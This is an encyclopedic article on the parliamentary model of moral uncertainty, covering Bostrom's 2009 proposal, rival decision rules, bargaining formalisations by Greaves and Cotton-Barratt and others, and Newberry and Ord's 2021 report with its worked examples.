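# The parliamentary model of moral uncertainty: Bostrom's 2009 proposal, the 2021 Newberry–Ord report and what came of them

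## Moral uncertainty and Bostrom's 2009 proposal

The parliamentary model is a proposal in moral philosophy about how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, works out what that parliament would decide, and does that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the idea in *Moral uncertainty* (2009), a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias, and described it as joint work with his Oxford colleague Toby Ord. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord write that Bostrom first suggested it in 2006.

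Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is correct, as distinct from not knowing the facts. Someone deciding whether to order meat may know all about how the animal lived and died and still not know whether eating it is wrong. A person's credence in a moral theory is the probability they assign to it being true.

Bostrom gives the case of someone who divides their credence between total utilitarianism, on which the best act produces the largest sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, on which happiness per person is what counts. An available act would add 5 units to total happiness and lower the average by 2. Creating a happy person who is less happy than everyone already alive can have this effect. For example, if four people have 15 units each, adding a fifth with 5 units raises the total from 60 to 65 and lowers the average from 15 to 13. The act is right according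 to total utilitarianism and wrong according to average utilitarianism. The difficulty is deciding what the person should do for each way of dividing credence between the two.

Under uncertainty about facts, standard decision theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest sum. Bostrom doubted that one could simply apply this procedure to moral uncertainty, since many moral theories hold that one should not always maximise expected utility. Candidate moral theories such as duty-based theories, contractarianism and virtue ethics also do not provide happiness totals to multiply by probabilities.

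Some philosophers hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's beliefs about the facts, but not on the person's beliefs about morality. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out, the question of how to act under moral uncertainty does not arise. The obvious reply is that people cannot look up the true principles and still have to decide. Newberry and Ord call the option a person should take, given their credences in all the theories, the "appropriate" one, and leave open what kind of "should" this is.

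### Three rival rules

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the moral theory in which one has the highest credence. It is easy to apply, but the result depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine a person who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and gives the other 10% to egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue their own interest. If the person divides the 90% evenly among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each has 9%, egoism becomes the favourite, and the person may have to do something they are 90% sure is wrong.

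Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two theories as one only if you are certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, answer with the example of a person who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of ninety-eight versions of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The versions rarely disagree with one another, but because they sometimes do, they count as separate theories, and the person must follow utilitarianism even when all ninety-eight agree against it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that anyone who finds this absurd is probably assuming that the ninety-eight belong together, in which case there is a right way of grouping theories and the rule can use it. He may be right,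 but someone still has to work out what that grouping is.

Gustafsson gave the rule up anyway, for a different reason. Take a person with 50% credence in each of two theories who is about to read an argument that will shift the balance to 60–40, one way or the other. The person will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on its rival, and a safe option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory always leads to the bold option. Before the argument arrives, the expected value of that plan on each theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the expected value of always playing safe is 4. A follower of the rule is therefore committed to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory they have any credence in. (The 60–40 split is one instance; the argument holds for any shift smaller than 25 points.)

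My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible. It handles the ten utilitarianisms, because their credences add up wherever they recommend the same act. But like My Favourite Theory, it takes no account of how much is at stake. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), a person has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is slightly better than B, and 49% in a theory on which A is enormously worse, and both rules recommend A.

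A case from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord is harder to dismiss. Susan has to allocate a medicine between a human and a chimpanzee, and is evenly divided on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on either view, while each of her other two options is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Both rules forbid only splitting, even though it seems a sensible way to hedge.

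Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) takes stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is how good or right an option is according to one moral theory, and MEC selects the option with the highest credence-weighted average. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives an example with made-up scores. A person with one third credence in Kantian ethics and two thirds in classical utilitarianism is deciding whether to lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. Telling the truth scores 10 on the Kantian theory and 1 on the utilitarian one; lying scores −100 and 2. The averages are 4 for telling the truth and −32 for lying, so under MEC the person should tell the truth, despite thinking it more likely than not that lying is right.

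The main argument for MEC is that moral uncertainty looks like other kinds of uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine a woman who does not know whether chickens are persons, and does not know whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

MEC, however, needs intertheoretic comparisons, which put what is at stake according to different theories on a common scale. In Bostrom's case, the verdict depends on the scale chosen. Let X be the credence in total utilitarianism. If one unit of average happiness counts the same as one unit of total happiness, the expected choiceworthiness of the act is 5X − 2(1 − X), which is positive when X exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If instead a fall of 2 in the average counts as 2 units for each of the five people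 in the example above, or 10 in all, the expression becomes 5X − 10(1 − X), and the act is appropriate only when X exceeds two thirds. Neither theory determines which rate is correct. Gustafsson thinks the one-for-one rate is implausible because average utilitarianism would then count for almost nothing in most choices, and he thinks every other rate is both arbitrary and worse. He also uses the problem of comparison to answer the complaint about stakes, because nobody can say that the stakes are higher on one theory than on another unless comparisons between theories make sense.

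The other standard objection to MEC is fanaticism, where a very improbable theory controls a decision because the stakes are enormous if it is true. Add to Baker's example a third theory, with a credence of one in a thousand, on which telling the truth scores −1,000,000 and lying scores 0. The average for truth-telling drops to about −996 and the average for lying stays near −32, so under MEC the person should now lie. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond that decision theory has the same problem with uncertainty about facts, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker is doubtful. One popular remedy caps how good or bad an outcome can be, but a person with any credence in a theory without a cap still faces the problem.

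### The parliament

Bostrom designed his procedure to avoid the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of following one's current favourite theory, while leaving room for unusual projects with large benefits.

1. List the moral theories, which must exclude one another, and give each a credence.
2. Give each theory seats in proportion to its credence. In a parliament of a hundred, a theory at 30% has thirty delegates, each of whom acts for that theory alone.
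3. Let the delegates bargain, offering support on one issue in return for support on another.
4. Let them vote.
5. Do what the parliament decides.

The model as it stands has an obvious flaw. If the option with the most votes wins, and everyone knows it, a theory with 51 delegates wins every vote and has no reason to bargain. A theory with 51% credence would therefore have complete control, and the model would reduce to My Favourite Theory.

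Bostrom and Ord therefore added what Bostrom called an extra trick. The delegates believe that the parliament chooses by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, a rule Newberry and Ord later named proportional chances voting. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

A small example, not Bostrom's, shows the effect of the false belief. Fifty-one delegates want A and forty-nine want B. Each side scores its own favourite at 10 and the other side's at 0, and both score a compromise, C, at 8. If the delegates knew that the majority rules, A would win. But because they believe in the lottery, the majority expects 5.1 and the minority 4.9 if everyone votes for their favourite. Both sides do better by voting for C, so C wins with all hundred votes. Each delegate compares 8 with about 5 on their own scale, without needing an exchange rate between the theories.

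The second purpose of the trick is to avoid the drawback of a real lottery, which would occasionally select an option that hardly anyone supported. Pretending to hold a lottery keeps the incentive to compromise, and because the option with the most votes is chosen, "we avoid paying the cost of the randomization", as Bostrom puts it.

Bostrom's example is a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in moral egoism. The parliament would mostly serve the person's own satisfaction but make concessions on the issues that matter most from a utilitarian standpoint. The person might give part of their income to research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and otherwise live selfishly.

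Bostrom did not derive this result, but the lottery belief helps explain how such a deal could arise. Suppose the parliament faces ten decisions, and the tenth is whether to donate. For the ninety egoist delegates, the first nine are worth 2 points each and the tenth 1 point. For the ten utilitarians, the first nine are worth 1 point each and the tenth 11. Without a deal, the egoists expect 90% of their 19 points, or 17.1, and the utilitarians expect 10% of their 20, or 2. If the utilitarians give up the first nine decisions in exchange for the tenth, the egoists get 18 and the utilitarians 11. Both sides gain, and when all hundred delegates vote as agreed, the actual count produces the outcomes they bargained for. The 2009 post gives no method for working out how large the donation should be.

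### Vote splitting

A commenter on the 2009 post called Harras pointed out that delegates who falsely believe every vote adds to an option's probability of being chosen have no reason to concentrate their votes, even though concentration decides the actual count. The objection came up again in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 thread on the discussion forum LessWrong in which participants tried to make the model precise.

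Suppose sixty delegates divide evenly over three nearly identical options, A1, A2 and A3, and forty back a rival, X. Each of the sixty scores their own favourite at 100, the other two at 99, and X at 0. No compromise is available, and there is no other issue on which to trade votes. If the sixty vote for their favourites, they believe they have a 60% chance of getting one of the three, and each expects 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 99 = 59.6. If they all unite behind A1, the supporters of A2 and A3 expect only 0.6 × 99 = 59.4, so they stay divided. X actually wins, because it has the most votes, 40 to 20 for each of the others. The sixty get an outcome they score at 0, although uniting behind any one of their options would have given each of them at least 99.

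The winning minority can be much smaller than this. If ninety delegates split evenly among eighteen similar options, each option gets five votes, and the other ten delegates can win by voting together. The person would then do something they were 90% sure was badly wrong. My Favourite Theory faces the same objection, except that its result depends on how theories are counted rather than how options are counted.

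One participant in the 2014 thread replied that the problem comes from plurality voting, in which each delegate votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, and that it arises only when there are more than two options. If delegates vote on the options in pairs, each of the three A options beats X by sixty to forty. Under approval voting, in which delegates may endorse as many options as they like, each A option gets sixty approvals and X gets forty. Another participant suggested eliminating options round by round, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds.

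Any of these repairs would solve the problem for the sixty delegates, but each has a drawback. Approval voting fits poorly with the pretended lottery. If the delegates believed that an option's chance of winning was proportional to its approvals, the sixty would hold 180 of the 220 approvals and expect to win 82% of the time, only because their side had three versions of one option on the ballot. Pairwise votes require someone to decide which pairs come up and in what order.

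### What Bostrom conceded

In a follow-up comment, reproduced in the thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom acknowledged that he and Ord had not defined the rule that sets the agenda. They also wanted to stipulate that delegates do not engage in blackmail, but had not fully specified what that excludes. The stipulation matters because a delegate who can threaten to block something vital may extract much larger concessions than their theory's credence warrants. The pretended lottery was also a postulate. Bostrom called the proposal "far from a complete formal model", but thought that people know enough about real parliaments for it not to be a complete black box. For instance, a view with more delegates has more influence, other things equal.

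In the post, Bostrom called the parliament "a kind of metaphor" that was "a bit under-determined" and not literally and exactly correct, but said it seemed to get things roughly right. He closed by asking readers for improvements. His opinion had changed little by 2014, when he again called the parliament a metaphor in a talk in Oxford. He said there that something like it looked "fairly robust", meaning that it was unlikely to have a totally crazy implication.

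## Attempts to specify the bargaining, from 2014 on

The most sustained early response to Bostrom's request for improvements was *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an attempt to find an exact mechanism for the negotiation between delegates. It used the method of the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work on a problem together through many small comments. The participants did not find a mechanism, but they identified several of the main difficulties and worked out one small case.

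### One-off decisions

One participant imagined a parliament with a single decision to make, in which fifty-one delegates think option A slightly better than B and forty-nine think A vastly worse. A wins, because there is no compromise option and no other issue on which the forty-nine could offer their support in exchange. The pretended lottery does not change this, since each delegate still does best by voting for their favourite. The participant called accepting A "pretty terrible" and thought it would be wrong to rule such cases out, because a person might face one important decision on their deathbed.

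Another participant proposed that the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, and agree on a rule covering all of them. Suppose two decisions are equally likely. Winning the first is worth 100 points to the minority and 1 to the majority, and for the second the numbers are reversed. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its votes, the majority expects about 25.8 points and the minority about 24.7. If they agree to leave each decision to the side with more at stake, both expect 50. The minority then gets its way in the deathbed case. But the answer depends on decisions that never arise, and someone has to specify what these are and how likely each one was.

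A third suggestion, which its own author called "quite ugly", was to add dummy bills that the delegates believe to be real and can trade on, but that nobody carries out. This has the same drawback, since whoever writes the dummy bills decides what the minority has to sell. (Negotiating only once the options are known can also produce cyclical preferences, which Newberry and Ord take up in their report.)

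### Threats

In a comment on Bostrom's post, quoted in the thread, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the delegates must not negotiate exactly like real agents, who can make threats. He asked whether any form of negotiation would produce the right answer, or whether negotiation was only an awkward way to approximate it.

One participant in the 2014 thread replied that threats are just one tactic clever delegates might think of, and proposed having each delegate follow a fixed algorithm that determines which deals to accept. Another option was to drop the delegates and keep only an algorithm inspired by parliaments. On lying, one participant argued that rational delegates would exaggerate how much they care about everything to get better terms. Another answered that, since the parliament is imaginary, one can simply stipulate that everyone's true preferences are visible.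 These stipulations seem reasonable in a thought experiment, but someone still has to choose the algorithm. Participants also reported failing to find a voting rule that stops a majority from permanently excluding the others, a particular worry for AI systems that build their own successors.

### Bargaining and averaging

One candidate algorithm from economics was the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is the result each party gets if they reach no agreement. If that point is fixed in advance, no party can improve its position by threatening to make it worse for the others.

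The method requires information about how strongly each party prefers one option to another, not just how it ranks them. One participant noted that utilitarian and egoist delegates might rank every combination of donations and personal conduct in opposite orders. Those rankings alone would not favour Bostrom's compromise of donating part of one's income.

One participant suggested that the disagreement point should be the outcome with no trade, in which each theory's favourite option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Another suggested the life of a typical person, who is kind to their family, tells white lies and cheats a little on their taxes.

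Owen Cotton-Barratt used the no-trade outcome to test a suspicion raised in the thread that bargaining is only an indirect way of rescaling each theory's scores and averaging them. In his example, the parliament is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or one between C and D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory I | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The theories are mirror images, so any rescaling based only on the pattern of the scores must treat them alike. With a credence of 2/3 in Theory I, the averages are 4/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so A wins. C and D tie at 2/3.

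Under Nash bargaining, Theory I gets its way two thirds of the time if there is no deal, so its expected score is 2/3 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 1. Theory II's expected score is 1/3 × 1½ = ½. An efficient deal gives Theory I its way on A first, because Theory II's delegates care less about that choice. But A alone gives Theory I an expected score of 1, the same as no deal, so it must also get some chance y of C. The expected scores are then 1 + y/2 and 1 − y, and the gains are y/2 and ½ − y. The product of the gains, y/4 − y²/2, is largest at y = ¼, so the bargain gives C a one in four chance.

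This calculation treats the theories as two equal parties, although Theory I has twice as many delegates. A later commenter pointed out that multiplying all the delegates' gains amounts to giving each theory an exponent proportional to its seats. The quantity to maximise becomes (y/2)^(2/3) × (½ − y)^(1/3). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 2/(3y) = 1/(3(½ − y)), so y = 1/3.

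Cotton-Barratt concluded that bargaining differs from any such rescaling. The difference is clearer at a credence of 70% in Theory I, where averaging selects C outright but the weighted bargain gives it a chance of only about 41%, than at a tie, where averaging allows any mixture of C and D. Another comment explained that a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that some rescaling will always fit the bargain after the fact. But the scale has to change with the credences, so bargaining is not averaging at a fixed exchange rate.

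### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version

Cotton-Barratt developed the idea with the philosopher Hilary Greaves in a paper that circulated in 2019 and appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out voting altogether and make the theories themselves the bargaining parties. For each option, including lotteries between options, they take the gain over the disagreement point on each theory, raise it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiply the results:

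(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u is the option's choiceworthiness, d is the score at the disagreement point, and p is the credence. The appropriate option is the one with the largest product.

Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten changes every option's product by the same factor, so the winner stays the same. The method therefore needs no intertheoretic comparisons. Dividing a theory into identical copies also leaves the winner unchanged, because x^0.3 × x^0.2 = x^0.5, whereas under My Favourite Theory it can change the winner. The method requires every theory to score options numerically and to treat risk in the standard way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this "a little awkward", since not all moral theories do, but MEC has the same limitation.

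The disagreement point is harder to settle, because there is no fact about what would happen if imaginary negotiations between theories broke down. One candidate is the "anti-utopia" point, which assigns each theory the worst score available to it. Another is the "random dictator" point, where a lottery weighted by credence decides which theory's top-ranked option is chosen. The point could also be set by something outside the bargain, such as the result of doing nothing.

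The choice of disagreement point can change which option wins. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker called Abdullah is unsure whether animals matter morally. On the theory that they do, cash transfers score 10, vegan leaflets 20 and eradicating a disease 15; on the humans-only theory, the scores are 10, 0 and 9. With equal credences and the worst score on each theory as the disagreement point, eradication wins, with gains of 5 and 9. Adding a migraine study that involves cruel experiments on rats, and scores −50 and 0, lowers the worst score on the animal theory to −50. The gains are then 60 and 10 for cash and 65 and 9 for eradication, so cash wins by 600 to 585 when the gains are multiplied. (The equal exponents do not affect the order.) Because an application that nobody would fund can change the decision in this way, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a reason to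 take the worst scores only from options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that cannot be improved on one theory without loss on another.

When there are only two options and the theories disagree, bargaining from the anti-utopia point produces a lottery weighted by credence. In the one-off case, A would get a 51% chance and B a 49% chance. This is less bad than a certain win for A, but the odds stay the same however much more is at stake on one side.

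Now suppose there are three options, which score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The middle option is the best bargain whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. At 80%, the best bargain is a lottery with a one-third chance of the first option and a two-thirds chance of the middle one. MEC would select the first option outright if it used these scores unadjusted.

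The most serious problem arises when someone has more than one decision to make. For example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She is evenly divided between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one.

| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
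| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, each has two options and she should toss a fair coin for each. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories, but she has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and supporting the homeless, which scores −9 on both. If she treats them as one decision, the disagreement point is −10 on each theory. Letting two die and funding work on extinction risk gains 19 over that point on both theories, so it easily wins.

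The joint answer is clearly better, but nobody can treat all the decisions in their life as a single choice, and no way of dividing them into smaller choices is obviously correct. MEC avoids the problem here, provided the moral issues are separable. With the scores in the table, a 19-point preference outweighs a 1-point preference on each issue, whether Jenny decides the issues together or separately.

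### The coin-flip objection

Many people who are unsure which cause matters most want to divide their donations. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who is torn between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. If each extra dollar to a charity does as much good as the last, then under MEC he should generally give everything to one of them. Under Nash bargaining from the anti-utopia point, he should split the money in proportion to his credences, which seems to count in favour of bargaining.

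But the formula rates splitting the money no higher than tossing a weighted coin for all of it. Suppose James has 60% credence in the theory that favours the poverty charity. Giving that charity 60% of the money has the same expected score, on each theory, as a 60% chance of giving it everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as content to toss a coin for the whole amount. The method includes aversion to risk about which theory is true, but not to risk about what will happen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer MEC's treatment, on which diminishing returns to each charity are the reason to split, and splitting without them is a mistake.

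richard_ngo (2019), in the forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, was unconvinced. People also like to spread their donations when they have no moral uncertainty, he wrote, and it seems reasonable to call that preference misguided. Why not say the same of the intuition against flipping a coin? This is a fair reply to the objection, but it also weakens one reason for liking the bargaining approach, since the desire to split may be equally misguided.

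### Their verdict

Bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC, but not immune. Suppose a theory with 99% credence assigns 1 to its favourite option, 0 to its rival's favourite and −1,000 to the disagreement point, while the rival, with 1% credence, assigns 1 to its own favourite and 0 to the other two outcomes. The bargain selects the 1% theory's favourite, because the 99% theory's delegates have far more to lose if negotiations fail.

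In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, in which each theory's scores are first rescaled to the same spread. They thought fanaticism was the best reason to resist that conclusion. In the abstract of the published version, however, they call it an open question which approach is superior.

### Proportional giving

Other philosophers began from the intuition about splitting. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, proposed dividing a person's resources among representatives of the moral theories, in proportion to the person's credence in each theory, and letting the representatives bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, developed this proposal in detail and compared it to a marketplace. Each representative owns a share of the resources, can spend it as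 they like, and makes a deal only if it is better than acting alone. The disagreement point is the outcome when they all spend their own shares.

If one theory favours deworming pills and another soup kitchens, the representatives have nothing to trade and the money is split. The coin-flip objection has less force here, because a lottery would benefit neither side. In another case, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the two donations would cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues score that result at 0 on both theories and giving everything to a malaria charity at 3 on both, so the representatives agree on the malaria charity.

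When a choice involves nothing divisible, each representative gets a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in their theory, and can make deals before the draw. Suppose a person has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. The two representatives have no deal to make. Under one version of the proposal, the person actually holds the lottery and so pushes the man one time in ten. Under another, the person selects the most probable result and leaves him alone. The three authors disagree about whether the lottery is acceptable. The second version resembles Bostrom's trick, and in a one-off choice it again lets a theory with 51% credence prevail over one with 49%, whatever is at stake.

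This approach recommends proportional giving largely because Kaczmarek and colleagues, as they say, "build in" proportionality as the default. The marketplace will therefore not do much to persuade someone who doubts that a 10% credence should come with 10% of the money. They also regard Jenny's case as the main challenge for bargaining approaches. Their initial view is that, in a series of choices, priority should go to the theory on which the present choice matters more than later ones. That gives the sensible answer for Jenny, but she still has to know which other choices to count.

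### Trading before the facts are known

The engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem in October 2014. He imagined Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who mostly cares about the near term. Both think the universe is equally likely to support about 10^120 computations or an unimaginably larger number. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he has, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be the smaller kind, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger kind. Eve expects to gain $450,000 on average. Tom also favors the deal, because much more is at stake for him in the larger universe.

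Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same deal with votes. Delegates who care about using the universe's resources well would give up influence in a small universe in return for more in a large one. The best current estimate is that the universe is small, so if the deal is binding, a person who once had substantial credence in total utilitarianism should now largely ignore that theory. Dai noticed that he still cared about the potential of a small universe, and asked whether he should stop.

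The problem directly affects the one-off decision, where bargaining before the decisions are known was supposed to protect a minority with a great deal at stake. Here the bargaining takes away a group's influence because of a universe that does not exist. But a commenter on Dai's post pointed out that a person whose theories cannot trade may choose an option that is worse than another on every theory they take seriously.

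One commenter objected that the parliament should make only conditional deals, which direct resources according to what people later discover. Someone replied in the comments that both sides would still support a deal that gives the egoist delegates more power if the future turns out to be short. Another commenter doubted that people could keep such agreements, since making huge sacrifices for the long-term future might leave someone less able to work on it. That would be a reason not to keep some deals, but not one that merely requires a person to care less. A third objection was that the parliament must either decide one thing at a time and miss good trades, or decide everything at once and become very hard to use. Newberry and Ord also discuss this choice. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai granted that a total utilitarian might have various reasons for not accepting the argument.

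In richard_ngo's 2019 thread, Dai called this a central open problem for the moral parliament and for moral uncertainty in general, and said that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper did not seem to address it. John Maxwell suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate, so that they would agree on how much the future counts relative to the present, but he suspected that similar problems could appear in another form. They probably would, because an egoist has only one life to benefit however large the universe is, and a total utilitarian would still offer favorable terms for influence in the larger universe.

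## Newberry and Ord's 2021 report

Newberry and Ord kept both the bargaining and the vote, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt kept only the bargaining. Their technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was the first formal account of the parliament, although Newberry and Ord say it falls short of a complete specification. They present the parliament as a family of possible methods, then recommend one way of voting and a rough way of deciding what to vote on.

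### Proportional chances voting

Under proportional chances voting, each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the vote, delegates may trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but, as in Bostrom's version, the option with the most votes actually wins. Because of this belief, any minority expects some chance of getting its way, and even a large majority has a reason to make concessions, since a small group's votes still affect the outcome the majority can expect.

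Drawing a single ballot at random, which voting theorists call Random Dictator, would give the same chances. Newberry and Ord think the name is misleading, since the delegates bargain first and the ballot may be for a compromise. But the bargaining works only if the delegates keep their promises. In the earlier example, fifty-one delegates favour A, forty-nine favour B, and everyone scores the compromise C at 8 out of 10. Once all hundred have agreed on C, the fifty-one can raise their expected score from 8 to 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 8 = 9.02 by voting for A instead. The forty-nine can also gain by voting for B, but if both sides break the agreement, each expects about 5 again. So the model needs binding agreements, though Newberry and Ord do not say so explicitly.

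Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, address this problem for real voters. They consider three factions, each with its own favourite, and a compromise that two of the factions like almost as much as their favourites. When voters act strategically, drawing a ballot at random gives each favourite a chance of winning equal to its faction's share of the voters, and gives the compromise no chance. Their method, MaxParC, puts the commitment on the ballot. A voter who rates an option at 13 approves of it only if fewer than 13% of voters do not approve of it. The method then draws one ballot at random and selects, from the options approved on it, the one with the most approvals overall. If everyone gives some compromise a positive rating, it is certain to win. A moral parliament could use a ballot like this without anyone having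 to assume that the delegates are trustworthy.

Heitzig and Simmons's analysis also counts against the pretended lottery. They argue that two factions can secure their compromise without making the third faction's votes worthless only if the voting method really uses chance. The moral parliament's final count involves no chance, so if the first two factions hold sixty of the hundred seats and agree on the compromise, the other forty delegates get nothing. The pretence therefore protects a minority mainly when there is a compromise that includes it.

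### Which decisions go to the parliament

Someone could ask their parliament about a single meal, about dinners in general, or about every choice they will ever face. Broader decisions give the delegates more to trade and make the person's conduct more consistent, but they also make it much harder to work out what the parliament would decide.

Newberry and Ord say that common sense should determine when a person convenes the parliament and which options go on the ballot. The parliament may suit a decision, for instance, when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined. Newberry and Ord point out that other approaches to moral uncertainty also take the decision and its options as given. The comparison is fair, but the other approaches do not depend on deal-making. A parliament's verdict can change with the number of other decisions open to bargaining, so the way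 decisions are separated from one another matters more in this approach.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord's main example is a choice of meal. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence between three forms of utilitarianism, which differ on whose welfare counts, and a duty-based view that forbids eating pork.

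| Theory | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine | Lentils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No Pork | 20% | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

(Human Welfare forbids the linguine and the lentils only because Kira would enjoy them less than the pie.)

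My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie, because Human Welfare has the highest credence. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. The example has too few numbers to apply MEC, but Newberry and Ord think it would probably select the lentils, since much more seems to be at stake on the views that count against the other two dishes.

Newberry and Ord also expect the parliament to choose the lentil curry, through bargaining among the delegates. Sixty of the hundred delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, and the ten for Animal Welfare strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly opposes the lentils, although few delegates would put them first. They describe this conclusion as a reasonable assessment, not a formal result.

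A count of the delegates' preferences, which Newberry and Ord do not give, suggests the opposite. The forty Human Welfare delegates prefer linguine to lentils because Kira would enjoy it more. The thirty for Vertebrate Welfare also prefer linguine, since on their view clams hardly matter. Ten delegates prefer lentils, and the twenty for No Pork are indifferent between the two. The ten have a reason to talk the others out of linguine, but in this one decision they have nothing to offer in return. Lentils are also the worst of the three dishes for Human Welfare, so its delegates would always do better by voting for pork than by accepting lentils for certain.

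Linguine is a much easier compromise. Suppose that Human Welfare scores pork at 10, linguine at 9 and lentils at 0, and that without a deal the No Pork delegates divide evenly between linguine and lentils. Pork and linguine then get forty votes each and lentils twenty, so the Human Welfare delegates expect a score of 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.6. If everyone except the Animal Welfare delegates votes for linguine, they expect 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork delegates also gain, because the deal removes any chance of pork, and linguine wins by ninety votes to ten. With other scores the deal might fail. If all the No Pork delegates then voted for lentils, pork would win with forty votes to thirty each for linguine and lentils, although sixty delegates consider pork impermissible.

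Lentil curry may still be what Kira ought to eat. The Animal Welfare delegates could get it by trading away their votes on other matters, but then the parliament would no longer be deciding about just one dinner. Replacing proportional chances voting with a rule that chooses whatever nobody strongly objects to would also select the lentils.

### The rival rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord also suggest that the other approaches to moral uncertainty are parliaments with different procedures. My Favourite Theory gives absolute power to the party with the most delegates. My Favourite Option is approval voting, and MEC is range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. Neither allows deals or strategic voting.

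Seen this way, the problem of intertheoretic comparisons becomes a question about how delegates may fill in their ballots. They might have to report their scores honestly on a common scale, or give their worst option 0 and their best option 1. In Kira's case, lentils can score at most 60 on ballots from 0 to 1, with 10 points from Animal Welfare, 20 from No Pork and up to 30 from Vertebrate Welfare. Linguine gets 50 from Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork, and wins if Human Welfare's delegates rate it at 0.3 or more, which adds at least 12 points. MEC then selects lentils only if the scale gives the animal-welfare and No Pork views more influence than they have on these ballots.

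The exercise could show that every approach is a parliament of some kind, in which case the parliamentary model might seem to add nothing. Newberry and Ord see this risk, but think the comparison lets philosophers borrow results from political theory. They leave open which parliaments are formally equivalent to which rules.

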